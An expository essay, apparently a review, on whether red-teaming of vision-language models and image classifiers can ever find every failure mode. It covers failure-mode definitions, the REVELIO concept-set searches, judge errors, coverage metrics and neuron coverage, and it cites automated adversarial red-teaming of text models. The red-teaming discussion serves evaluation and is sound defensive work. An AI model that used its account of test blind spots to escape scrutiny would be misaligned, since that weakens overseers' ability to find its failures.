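# When can red-teaming of vision models be said to have found all failure modes?

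## What it would mean to have found every failure mode

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines it broadly as methodically testing a system from an adversary's position to learn how safe and secure it is. With generative AI, the practice has spread beyond security, and testers now also try to provoke answers that are wrong or unwanted. Some write their probes by hand, and others use programs to generate them. *DAMAGeR* (2025), a conference tutorial by Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, recommended a mixture of the two and reserved its last half hour for what red-teaming cannot address. Nobody has settled when such a search is good enough. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of the practice, found no consensus on its scope, its structure or the criteria for assessing it. Testers did not always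 specify a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have.

Three kinds of model work with images. An image classifier takes an image and returns a label, such as "stop sign". A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. An image generator takes a text description and returns an image, so red-teamers vary the description and look for failures in the image. Testing any of these models requires a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an output is a failure.

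A search for a vision model's failures can be literally complete only over a bounded set of inputs, and only if someone has proved the model safe on that whole set or tested every input in it with a reliable judge. Any other claim of completeness is limited. It may hold only for a list of conditions, up to some failure rate, or against a certain kind of attacker, and it needs evidence suited to that limit.

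### Failures and failure modes

Suppose a carmaker installs a VLM that takes each frame from a forward camera and outputs "stop", "slow down" or "continue". (The example and all its figures are invented.) In one frame, shot at dusk, a cyclist is four metres ahead in the lane, and the model outputs "continue". The rule for that scene is "stop", so this is a failure, meaning a single input on which the model's output breaks a stated rule. The testers then collect 100 more frames of cyclists in the lane at dusk, and the model fails on 70 of them. They have now found a failure mode, which is a describable set of inputs on which the model fails at or above a stated rate.

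The distinction between a failure and a failure mode determines what to count, because 500 failing frames might be 500 unrelated errors or 500 instances of one failure mode.

*Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests real models on nearly the same task, using scenes from a driving simulator and the same three answers. It describes a scene by its concepts (cyclist, barrier, fog, far away) and defines f(C) as the probability that a model answers wrongly on a random image containing the set of concepts C. That set is a failure mode when f(C) ≥ τ, with the threshold τ set at 60 percent. In one individual failure, Gemini 3 Flash advised slowing down for a cyclist who was close enough to need an emergency stop, and the simulated car hit the cyclist. One failure mode was a distant barrier in fog, for which Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised an emergency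 stop, and this was wrong because needless braking also breaks the rule.

An unlimited number of images can contain the same concepts, so nobody can compute f(C) exactly. A failure mode is therefore an estimate about a population of inputs, unlike a single failure, which is a fact about one input.

Some researchers instead use "failure mode" to mean a cause of failure. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and Sistu, 2026) identifies two. In perceptual failure, the visual information needed to answer a question is not linearly encoded in the model's activations, so a linear probe cannot read it out. In cognitive failure, the information is there, but the model does not connect it properly with language. In this sense, a list of two failure modes might well be complete without identifying the road scenes in which the model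 fails.

### Why "all" is hard

One failing frame proves that a failure exists, but a thousand correct answers don't logically guarantee a correct answer on the next frame. Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) made the same point about software, stating that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years.

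The number of possible images is far larger. A black-and-white thumbnail of 8 by 8 pixels has 64 pixels, each with two possible values, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible images, about a thousand times Dijkstra's count. Checking a million of them a second would take about 585,000 years. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, still much too coarse to drive by, consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels × 3 colour channels), each with 256 possible values. That gives 256³⁰⁷² images, or roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸. A VLM also takes text as input, which multiplies the total again.

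Almost all of those images are static that no camera will ever record, so the raw count overstates how many need testing. But nobody has a list of the images a camera will record. Evaluators therefore tend to count combinations of conditions instead of pixels, which gives a smaller number but still too many to test exhaustively. Chaudhary and colleagues used 30 driving concepts, which combine into 2³⁰ sets, about a billion, or fewer without impossible ones such as clear and rainy weather together. Each search was limited to 1,000 queries and used five on every set it tried, so it covered 200 sets, about one in 5.4 million. A search took three to four hours. At that pace, covering all billion sets one search at a time would take roughly 2,000 years. Chaudhary and colleagues write that they would ideally reveal all the failure modes, but they settle for a "best-effort search".

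A search that covers so little of the space may miss failure modes that the model has. Chaudhary and colleagues also tested VLMs on an indoor task, spotting household hazards. A random search of 200 concept sets found no failure modes in Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the same budget, a guided search, which used its early results to predict where failures would lie, found failure modes in 11 sets, or 5.5 percent. The researchers then tested the worst ten on 20 new images each, and the model still failed at least 80 percent of the time on eight of them.

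A better search can still miss failures that a worse one finds. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a search that learned from its own successes through reinforcement learning covered 126 skills, while the simpler methods covered at most 109 each. But the simpler methods reached six skills that the reinforcement-learning searches missed.

The positive half of the asymmetry also needs qualifying, because it holds for individual failures but not always for failure modes. A failure mode is an estimate, so it can turn out not to be real. In the same indoor task, a second guided search found apparent failure modes in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the model failed only about 2 percent of the time on fresh images from the search's ten worst sets.

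Finding no failures can be evidence that a model is acceptable if the tester adds a premise about where the tests came from. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the strength of this evidence for harmful answers to text prompts. The calculation compares a risky model, which does harm on 1 percent of prompts, with an acceptable one, which does so on 0.5 percent. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds shift toward the acceptable model by a factor of about 14. If both rates are ten times smaller, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Dijkstra's remark is therefore correct about proof but understates the evidence that testing can provide, at least for failures common enough that a test of that size would probably have found one.

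### Four claims that "complete" can stand for

When evaluators call a search complete, they may be making any of four claims:

- (a) No failing input exists in a stated set.
- (b) The evaluators tested every condition in a declared space, which is the set of inputs or conditions that they say they are searching.
- (c) The failure modes not yet discovered together occur below a stated rate in a stated distribution of inputs.
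- (d) Attackers of a stated kind, making a stated effort, found nothing more.

Claim (a), the literal one, requires an exhaustive test or a proof. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to Dijkstra's rule, which is that a function with a finite set of inputs can be tested on all of them. The carmaker could take one photograph of a junction, render it at 256 brightness levels and 64 camera offsets, and run all 16,384 versions overnight. If every answer is right, that set contains no failing input, and this conclusion requires no statistical inference.

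Errors by the judge and randomness in the model's answers can both spoil such a test. Suppose that 50 of the versions fail and the judge has a 95 percent chance of catching each, independently of the rest. The chance of catching all 50 is then about 8 percent, so the carmaker will most likely miss a few. As an example of randomness, Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. Testing such an input only once would miss the failure about half the time.

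When the set is too large to test exhaustively, claim (a) needs a certificate in the strict sense, a proof that the output stays correct over the whole set. Dijkstra drew the same conclusion about his multiplier, arguing that a tester who treats the mechanism as a black box cannot convincingly show that it is correct, so the argument has to use its internal structure.

Repeated testing can get close to claim (a) under a condition that is hard to check. A theorem in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) covers a fixed, finite set of N possible attacks that testers probe in rounds. If every attack that still works has a probability of at least ε of turning up in the next round, then the probability that any remains after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. With 1,000 attacks and an ε of 1 percent (illustrative figures), 986 rounds bring that bound below 5 percent.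 But that minimum has to hold for every working attack, including those nobody has imagined. If the testers' method can never produce a certain working attack, the condition fails and the theorem does not apply.

The evidence for claim (b) is a written list of conditions, a log of the tests run under each, and some check that the images match the conditions listed for them. If the carmaker lists four kinds of weather, three of light, ten hazards and three distances, it has 360 combinations, and 20 frames of each come to 7,200. It can then truthfully say that it tested every condition it declared, however the model performed. But if nobody put deer on the list, the log contains no evidence about deer. And 20 frames are a small sample of what one combination can look like, so the tests can miss a narrower failure mode, such as one involving cyclists in fog who wear reflective jackets, within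 a combination that the log marks as done.

*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for testing driving software in simulation, has a stopping rule that combines this kind of record with others. Required conditions must have no unresolved gaps. Over a recent window of runs, the growth in coverage and the number of new failure modes must both be small, and the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure rate must be narrow. Meeting the rule shows that more runs of the same sort would reveal little new, which is useful to know but much weaker than claim (a).

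For claim (c), the evaluators need independent draws from a distribution they can name, and a calculation that turns the results into a rate with a confidence level. In the simplest case, which Kaur gives, evaluators who get no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the harm rate is below 0.57 percent. But the total rate can be low even when many failure modes remain undiscovered. If ten thousand failure modes each turn up once in a billion frames, together they affect at most one frame in 100,000, so the carmaker could truthfully claim a rate under 1 in 50,000 without having found any of them.

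The second limit is that the figure applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests. Kaur considers a case where all the failures lie in inputs that are very rare in the test distribution but make up almost all of real use. A model could then pass any number of tests and still fail nearly every time in use. Clean results on frames from a Californian summer therefore set no upper bound on the failure rate in a Norwegian winter, unless someone can show that the two are alike in the ways that affect failure. Kaur also measured the gap for text, comparing two public benchmarks of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is reason enough not to assume that test frames resemble real road scenes, although it is not direct evidence about them.

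Random sampling provides little support for claim (d), because an attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. Someone who can arrange the scene can exploit a failure that is too rare to matter on ordinary roads. The evidence therefore has to start from a threat model and a record of who attacked, with what access to the model, for how long and with which tools. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats red-teaming as a way to estimate a quantity that is undefined until someone states a probabilistic threat model. If ten contractors spend a week attacking the model and can only send images and read answers, the carmaker learns something about attackers like them, but very little about someone who has a copy of the model.

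Effort is also easy to overcount. When an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the answer to the last, Kaur counts the whole adaptive search as one trial. An independent trial starts from scratch with a different operator or random seed. The attackers also need a positive control, a model known to have the failure. Without one, they can't tell whether they found nothing because the model is sound or because their attacks are weak. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their own procedure succeeds against one.

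## Defining a failure mode and measuring how much was tested

To claim they have found every failure mode, evaluators need a rule for counting failure modes and a measure of how much of the declared space they have tested. Different rules give very different counts for the same model, and most coverage measures can reach 100 percent when some failure modes have not been found. REVELIO, the method Chaudhary and colleagues used in their driving and household tests, defines its terms precisely enough to show why.

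### From a scene to a failure rate

REVELIO describes an image as a scene graph, a network whose nodes are objects and whose edges are relations such as "in front of". Both nodes and edges can have attributes such as distance or material. A concept is a small part of a scene graph. For example, the concept "cyclist" is a cyclist node linked to the car's own node by the relation "front". There are 30 concepts for driving and 33 for household hazards. Some of the driving concepts are modifiers, which only change an attribute, such as the weather from clear to rainy.

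For each set of concepts, the system generates images that contain all of them and varies everything else at random. Road scenes come from CARLA, a driving simulator, and kitchen scenes from an image generator. With five images per set and a threshold of 60 percent, a set counts as a failure mode if the model gets at least three images wrong.

The judge is a set of written rules that determine the right answer from the concepts. For example, an obstacle in the lane requires an emergency stop even if the light is green. The researchers checked these rules by simulating 200 driving scenes, and the outcomes agreed with the rules every time.

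### What the searches found and what held up

Chaudhary and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which 200 sets to test. Random search picks them blindly. Beam search starts from single concepts and keeps extending the sets that fail most, with some preference for variety. The Gaussian-process search uses beam search to choose the first half of its sets, then fits a statistical model to the results to predict which other sets are likely to fail.

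The table shows the share of tested sets that met the threshold. The researchers also retested each search's ten worst sets, and the table shows how many had a failure rate of at least 80 percent on 20 new images.

| Task and model | Random: sets failing | Beam: sets failing | Gaussian process: sets failing | Beam: held up | Gaussian process: held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, Gemini 3 Flash (medium thinking) | 1.5% | 6.5% | 10.5% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
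| Driving, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0% | 24.0% | 27.0% | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Driving, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 48.0% | 60.5% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Driving, Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0% | 41.0% | 51.5% | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Driving, GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27.5% | 42.0% | 52.5% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Indoors, Gemini 3 Flash (medium thinking) | 0.5% | 13.2% | 4.5% | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Indoors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 8.4% | 5.5% | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
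| Indoors, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Indoors, Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.5% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Indoors, GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.0% | 6.1% | 1.0% | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In driving, the Gaussian-process search found the most failure modes in every model, and the second test confirmed nearly all of its worst sets. Indoors, beam search usually reported more failure modes, but the second test confirmed fewer of them. Some of the indoor numbers are low because many of the retested sets had never met the threshold in the first place. For example, the Gaussian-process search found only three failure modes in Qwen3-VL, so most of its ten worst sets had not met it.

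That explanation doesn't work for beam search on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The search reported well over ten failure modes, but the model failed on only 2 percent of new images for the worst ten. If that was also the true failure rate during the search, each set of five images had about a 1 in 13,000 chance of producing three or more failures, so bad luck can't account for ten such sets. Something else must have differed between the search and the second test. One possible cause is the image generator, which sometimes fails to draw what the prompt describes.

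The number of images per set also affected the results. When the researchers used ten images instead of five for Gemini at medium thinking, the share of driving sets that met the threshold fell from 6.5 to 2.0 percent with beam search, and from 10.5 to 4.5 percent with the Gaussian-process search. For indoor sets, the share with beam search fell from 24.7 percent to zero, but the paper's main results give 13.2 percent for the same five-image search, so the starting figure is unstable. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the drop to more reliable estimates. That is probably part of the reason, but the fixed budget also limited the search to 100 sets, and it may have followed a different path through them.

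### Why testing every set still misses failure modes

Of the billion sets that REVELIO's 30 driving concepts can form, only 4,525 contain three or fewer concepts: 30 single concepts, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Testing each of these with five images would take 22,625 queries, about 23 times REVELIO's budget for one search, or three to four days at the reported pace. That is practical for a carmaker, which could then truthfully say that it had tested every set of up to three concepts.

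Even a complete sweep couldn't show that it had found every failure mode in those sets. Suppose the model's true failure rate on one set is exactly 60 percent. The test misses the failure mode if two or fewer of the five images produce a failure. The chance of no failures is 0.4⁵, or 1.0 percent. The chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴, or 7.7 percent, and the chance of exactly two is 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³, or 23.0 percent. The test therefore has a 32 percent chance of missing the failure mode. If the model has ten failure modes like this, a complete sweep has only about a 2 percent chance of finding all ten.

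The same sweep also produces false alarms. A set with a true failure rate of 10 percent has a 0.9 percent chance of producing three or more failures in five images. If all 4,525 sets had that rate, the carmaker would expect to report about 39 failure modes in a model that had none.

REVELIO's results contain a likely example of a missed failure mode. In the driving test of Gemini 3 Flash at its low thinking setting, 1 percent (two) of the 200 sets from random search met the threshold. But in a retest of the ten worst sets, three failed on at least 80 percent of the new images. If both figures come from the same run, at least one of those three had scored below 60 percent the first time.

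Using more images doesn't make it easier to detect a failure mode whose true rate is exactly at the 60 percent threshold. The chance of missing it is 37 percent with ten images and 40 percent with 20, because the estimated rate often falls just below 60 percent. More images do help when the true rate is well above the threshold. At a true rate of 80 percent, the chance of a miss falls from 5.8 percent with five images to 3.3 percent with ten and 1.0 percent with 20.

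Evaluators can deal with this by flagging sets on little evidence and then retesting them. If the carmaker flags every set with at least one failure in five images, it misses 1 percent of the failure modes at the 60 percent threshold. It also flags 41 percent of the sets whose true rate is 10 percent, so it needs a second round with many more images to rule them out. An honest claim then includes two rates, the one that defines a failure mode and a higher one at which the test would almost certainly have detected it.

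### Concepts that fail together

Testing concepts one at a time would require far fewer tests, but it doesn't predict their combined effect. To check this, Chaudhary and colleagues calculated the failure rate expected for two concepts A and B if their effects were independent. This rate is F(A) + F(B) − F(A)F(B), where F(A) and F(B) are the average failure rates of the sets containing each concept.

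For Gemini at medium thinking, sets with distant debris failed 24.4 percent of the time and sets with an emergency vehicle failed 18.6 percent of the time. The formula gives 38.5 percent for sets with both, but the observed rate was 55.0 percent. Other pairs failed less often than the formula gives. Sets with a traffic cone failed 17.3 percent of the time and sets with a nearby obstruction 27.0 percent, but sets with both failed only 5.7 percent of the time, compared with an expected 39.7 percent. Indoors, sets with an upright glass and a standing toddler failed 35.4 percent of the time, compared with an expected 21.8 percent. When the glass was tipped instead, the model never failed, although the expected rate was 38.9 percent.

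The researchers tentatively explain some of the drops this way. One simulated town seems to bias Gemini toward "continue", and a conspicuous second object, such as a police officer or a large obstruction, may override that bias. The exact sizes of the effects are doubtful because all these comparisons use small samples. Each driving pair appeared in only two to seven sets, and the search had chosen those sets because they looked promising.

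Even so, given this pattern, a carmaker that finds no failures when it tests debris and emergency vehicles separately can't conclude that the two are safe together. It also can't assume that a failing scene will still fail if it adds another hazard.

### One failure mode or five

The five worst sets of driving concepts that the Gaussian-process search listed for Gemini at medium thinking all included distant debris and the same simulated town. One set had only those two concepts, and each of the others added one more: an intersection, a green light, nearby debris or clear weather. REVELIO counts these as five failure modes, but a developer who wanted to repair the model might reasonably count them as one.

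Merging and splitting categories can also make failure modes appear or disappear, because the failure rate of a broad category is the weighted average of the rates of its parts. Suppose the carmaker's VLM fails on 80 percent of frames showing a cyclist in fog who wears a reflective jacket, and on 4 percent of frames showing other cyclists in fog. If one in ten cyclists in fog wears such a jacket, the overall rate is about 12 percent. With τ at 60 percent, "cyclists in fog" isn't a failure mode, but splitting the category by clothing reveals one. A failure mode disappears if a category with a 90 percent failure rate is merged with an equally common one with a 20 percent rate, because the combined rate is 55 percent, which is below τ.

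Evaluators have to set the failure categories and the threshold for failure before they search. Otherwise, they could claim to have found all failure modes by merging any remaining failures with cases the model handles well.

Another approach derives the groups from the failures. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) clustered similar images that a classifier had got wrong and treated each cluster as one fault. To test whether a cluster had a single underlying cause, the researchers retrained the classifier on 85 percent of the images in that cluster and tested it on the rest. If so, retraining should correct the errors on the remaining images in that cluster but not those in other clusters.

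Across the ten largest clusters, retraining one classifier on some of a cluster's images raised its accuracy from zero to about 67 percent on that cluster's remaining images and to about 28 percent on the other clusters. A second classifier showed nearly the same gap. The clusters clearly correspond to something in the model, but because the repair also fixed more than a quarter of the failures in other clusters, the results suggest that the faults are not sharply separated. Counting failure modes by repair is attractive because it relates to what developers do, but it requires access to retrain the model and can only group failures that someone has already found.

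### Four ways to sort failures

Evaluators can sort failures by harm, attack technique, visual skill or operating condition. The carmaker's VLM, for example, ignored the cyclist at dusk. That failure would be "collision with a person" in a list of harms, perhaps "judging distance" in a list of skills, and "cyclist, in lane, dusk" in a list of operating conditions. It would not appear in a list of attack techniques, because nobody attacked the model.

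REVELIO's household list is organized mostly by hazard, with groups for spills, sharp objects, chemicals, fire, electricity, hot surfaces and broken glass. Lists like this are short, and they help the people responsible for a product decide which failures matter most. But a tester can't work out which images to try from a category like "risk of a burn".

A list of attack techniques tells the tester what to run, but it grows whenever somebody invents an attack, and two entries may exploit the same flaw. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) discusses two standard techniques, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Both use the model's gradients to find changes to an image that people don't notice but that alter the model's answer. If a model fails under both, the tester still doesn't know whether it has one flaw or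 two.

Visual skills, such as counting or reading signs, are the most useful categories for repair, but a single scene may require several of them, so the evaluator has to work out which one the model lacked. Chaudhary and colleagues tried to separate perception from decision-making by adding true-or-false statements about the scene to the driving question. Gemini at medium thinking recognised a nearby obstruction 97.6 percent of the time, but recognised that the car was approaching an intersection only 20.9 percent of the time. It failed 27.0 percent of the question sets in both groups, but the obstruction failures seem to come from the decision and the intersection failures from perception.

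Operating conditions are the best basis for a claim of coverage, because testers can list them, render them and count the combinations. The carmaker might still use a list of harms to decide how many tests to run under each condition. But a list of harms, like any list written in advance, contains only what its writers thought of.

To include unforeseen kinds of failure, the list needs an "other" category and a written rule for making new categories from it. The search also needs some inputs that don't come from the list, such as random frames from cars on the road. Suppose the carmaker collects 500 failures this way and 40 fit no existing category. If reviewers or a clustering program find that 25 of the 40 involve deer, the carmaker adds "deer" to the list and tests it in every kind of weather and light. Adding the category lowers the coverage figure, as it should. The rate at which new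 categories appear can also help estimate how many remain.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's errors can create failure modes as well as hide them. Two of REVELIO's researchers reviewed 200 images from the household test, 21 of which the VLM had answered incorrectly. They attributed four of the 21 errors to bad images, such as a tipped glass with no visible spill. Another seven came from a debatable rule that a toddler near a covered electrical socket is at no risk of shock. The cover was hard to see in some of these images, and the reviewers considered the VLM's caution plausible. That leaves ten clear errors.

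The debatable rule distorts the results more than the scattered bad images do, because it affects every image of the same kind. Covered sockets appear in many of the worst household sets the searches reported, across several models. If the robot's owner decides that caution near a covered socket is acceptable, some of those failure modes disappear without any change to the model. The same is true of the driving rule that treats an emergency stop for a distant barrier as a failure.

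The judge's errors can greatly change the observed failure rate. If p is the true failure rate on a set, s is the share of failures that the judge catches, and a is the share of correct answers that it wrongly marks as failures, the observed rate is sp + a(1 − p). If p is 70 percent and the judge catches 80 percent of failures with no false alarms, the observed rate is 56 percent, so a real failure mode falls below the threshold. If p is only 10 percent and the judge catches every failure, but a bad rule makes it reject 60 percent of correct answers, the observed rate is 64 percent, and the evaluators report a failure mode that doesn't exist.

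If the evaluators know s and a, they can rearrange the formula to get the true rate, p = (observed rate − a) / (s − a). They need to measure s and a separately for each kind of scene, because an average over all scenes would hide a rule that is wrong only about sockets.

Bad images can also hide failures. The reviewers found image problems in 37 cases where the VLM had given the expected answer. If an image doesn't show the hazard it was supposed to show, a correct answer doesn't show how the model handles that hazard. A model that reports a spill because the question mentions one would even get credit for describing something that isn't there. Chaudhary and colleagues, however, present these 37 cases as a sign that the evaluation is robust.

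### Counting categories and combinations

A coverage measure needs certain properties if testers are going to use it to decide when they have tested enough. Kim and colleagues require that it never decrease when someone adds a test, that it not depend on the order of the tests, and that it have a known maximum. Counting the categories that the tests have reached satisfies all three requirements.

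Measured coverage depends on what counts as reaching a category. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses six threat categories for text models, including data exfiltration and inappropriate tool use, and defines coverage as the share of categories in which at least one prompt produced a failure. Its search found 47 vulnerabilities in the language model GPT-OSS-20B and covered all six categories, while human experts with the same budget found 12.

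This measure encourages testers to search across categories instead of producing many variants of one attack, but it is the wrong measure for a claim of completeness. A category counts only when the model fails in it, so six failures, one in each category, are enough to reach 100 percent. A model with no weaknesses would score zero, however thorough the testing. For completeness, the carmaker should count a category as covered once it has received a set number of valid tests, whatever the results.

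Counting combinations is more demanding. Combinatorial testing, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long promoted for ordinary software, is based on the idea that most faults involve only a few interacting factors. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the fraction of valid combinations of t factor values that a data set contains. With t = 2, the measure counts pairs such as "fog and cyclist".

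The carmaker's 360 combinations of weather, light, hazard and distance contain only 133 different pairs. Each scene contains six pairs, and 40 well-chosen scenes can cover all 133, which gives 100 percent two-way coverage. But each scene contains only four triples, so those 40 scenes cover at most 160 of the 366 possible triples, or 44 percent. They cover 11 percent of the full combinations. The carmaker could report any of these three figures for the same tests, so a coverage percentage means little unless the value of t is also reported.

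Even if every pair is covered, some pairs may have been tested with too few images. A single image of a cyclist in fog is enough to count that pair as covered, but if the model fails on 60 percent of such images, a test with one image will miss the failure mode 40 percent of the time. The carmaker should therefore report the smallest number of valid images used for any pair, along with the percentage of pairs covered.

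*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) also notes that testers have to divide continuous quantities into a finite number of values before they can count anything. In REVELIO, for example, barriers, debris and large obstructions are either 2 to 4 metres or 15 to 25 metres ahead of the car, so a test could cover every combination of these categories without ever showing the model a barrier at ten metres.

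All of these figures also depend on a list that may be incomplete. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* partly avoids this problem with a second measure, the share of combinations in one data set that are missing from another. Suppose frames from the carmaker's fleet contain all 133 pairs on the original list and ten more that involve deer. The tests lack ten of the 143 pairs seen on the road, or 7 percent. This comparison reveals the gap if somebody has labelled the deer, while ordinary t-way coverage would still be 100 percent.

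### Spread in an embedding space

Labelling every condition is laborious, and some differences between images are hard to name. Evaluators can instead use a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have embeddings that are close together. They can then measure how much of the embedding space the test images cover. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue for measures that don't depend on the tested model's internal structure, partly because structural measures take a lot of work to recompute every time developers retrain the model.

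One such method, Input Distribution Coverage by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), combines an embedding with combinatorial testing. A variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them, represents each image by a small number of features. The method counts the combinations of feature values that the tests have covered. According to Kim and colleagues, this measure correlates strongly with fault detection.

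Some evidence also supports simpler measures of spread. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* drew 60 random test sets of each of several sizes and compared each set's diversity with the number of fault clusters represented in it. For four classifiers trained on small images, the correlation between faults and geometric diversity, a measure of how widely the images spread in a feature space, ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. More diverse test sets tended to find more faults, but the relationship was weak.

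The measure also depends on which differences the embedding represents. Kim and colleagues point out that two images can look identical to a person but produce very different activity in a model, as adversarial examples do. An embedding that reflects human perception would treat these images as duplicates, while one based on the tested model's activity would separate them but might place two obviously different scenes close together.

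Covering an embedding space can also take surprisingly few images. Kim and colleagues used a clustering method from earlier work to divide the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, into 40 clusters. One image from each cluster was enough to cover them all. Those 40 images may represent the variety of the collection quite well, but nobody would accept them as a substitute for testing the other 9,960. For the carmaker, an embedding is most useful for finding road frames that lie far from every test image, because a person can look at those frames and decide whether the list of conditions needs another entry.

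### Neuron coverage

Software engineers often measure which lines of a program their tests have run. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a counterpart for neural networks. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. The idea is that if no test has activated a neuron, there may be behaviour that depends on it and that nobody has examined.

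*DeepXplore* argued for neuron coverage by comparing it with code coverage. A small number of inputs could run 100 percent of the code in every network it examined while covering less than 34 percent of the neurons. Code coverage is a poor measure for neural networks because nearly every input runs the same lines. Inputs from different classes also activated more distinct neurons than inputs from the same class, and a search that tried to raise neuron coverage generated more diverse inputs.

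Simple neuron coverage is also easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100 percent of the neurons, and reports that unusual behaviour can still appear after full coverage. *DeepGauge* (2018) criticised using a single threshold for all neurons, because their output ranges differ widely, and introduced finer measures. One divides each neuron's normal range into sections and counts how many the tests have reached. Others check for outputs outside the normal range, or record which neurons in a layer are most active.

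Finer measures are harder to saturate, but they may not find more faults. Several studies tested whether they do, and most results were discouraging. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with the CLEVER score, an estimate of how much an image must change before the classifier's answer changes. For basic neuron coverage, the correlation was between −0.16 and −0.29, so higher coverage went with slightly lower robustness.

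In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests designed to raise neuron coverage. The tests with higher coverage detected fewer defects, looked less natural and produced a narrower range of predictions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the coverage target and measured the effect on the tests.

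*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that coverage seemed to find faults in earlier work because the methods that raised it were often also searching for adversarial inputs. Such inputs exist almost everywhere in the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, so a search for them will find them whether or not it increases coverage.

The random test sets in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* avoid that complication because they were not built by searching for adversarial images. Across the same four classifiers and five test set sizes, the correlation between basic neuron coverage and the number of faults was statistically significant in only two of 20 comparisons. Spread in the feature space did better, though its correlation with the number of faults was still weak.

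One reasonable reply in defense of coverage is that coverage-driven tests may find different defects from other tests. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared them with attacks that follow the model's gradients, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated that work. The replication confirmed that the coverage-driven methods were less effective, but retraining a model on gradient-based attacks didn't repair the defects that the coverage-driven methods had found. A carmaker that dropped those methods because they find fewer failures might therefore miss failures that its other tests don't reach.

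The other reply is that the studies used too narrow a standard. Kim and colleagues note that most evaluations of coverage have used adversarial examples as the faults and given little attention to ordinary inputs that a model gets wrong. They also argue that coverage differs from the power to reveal faults, since a single test that exposes a fault has low coverage, while a broad set of ordinary tests may have high coverage and expose nothing. This is a fair defence of coverage as a record of what the tests reached, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that high coverage means few faults remain.

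Their own study shows that even the record of what was tested can be unreliable. It examines Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure that avoids thresholds by using the variance of neuron outputs and the covariance between them. Suppose that two tests give one neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though more has been tested. The measure therefore ignores any test that would lower the total, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In this example, the final value is 62.5 if the ±5 tests come first and 100 if the ±10 tests come first. On real classifiers, shuffling the same test images changed the result by up to 10.4 percent. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to tell when they have finished.

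Most of this research used image classifiers of an older design. VLMs generally use transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and the nearest recent evidence comes from text. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of coverage measures on transformer language models. The measures tracked the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and the number of categories the inputs came from in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the number of adversarial inputs only slightly, by 4.56 percent according to the paper's abstract and 3.35 percent according to its introduction.

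As a control, Ren and colleagues also compared inputs that caused errors with inputs that merely contained random noise. Both raised coverage because both were new to the model, and the error-causing inputs raised it by only 0.32 percent more. The figure may differ for images, but the control would work just as well. If adding static to old frames raises the carmaker's neuron coverage almost as much as adding frames on which the model fails, the increase is no evidence that the search is getting closer to the remaining failure modes.

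## Search methods and what each one misses

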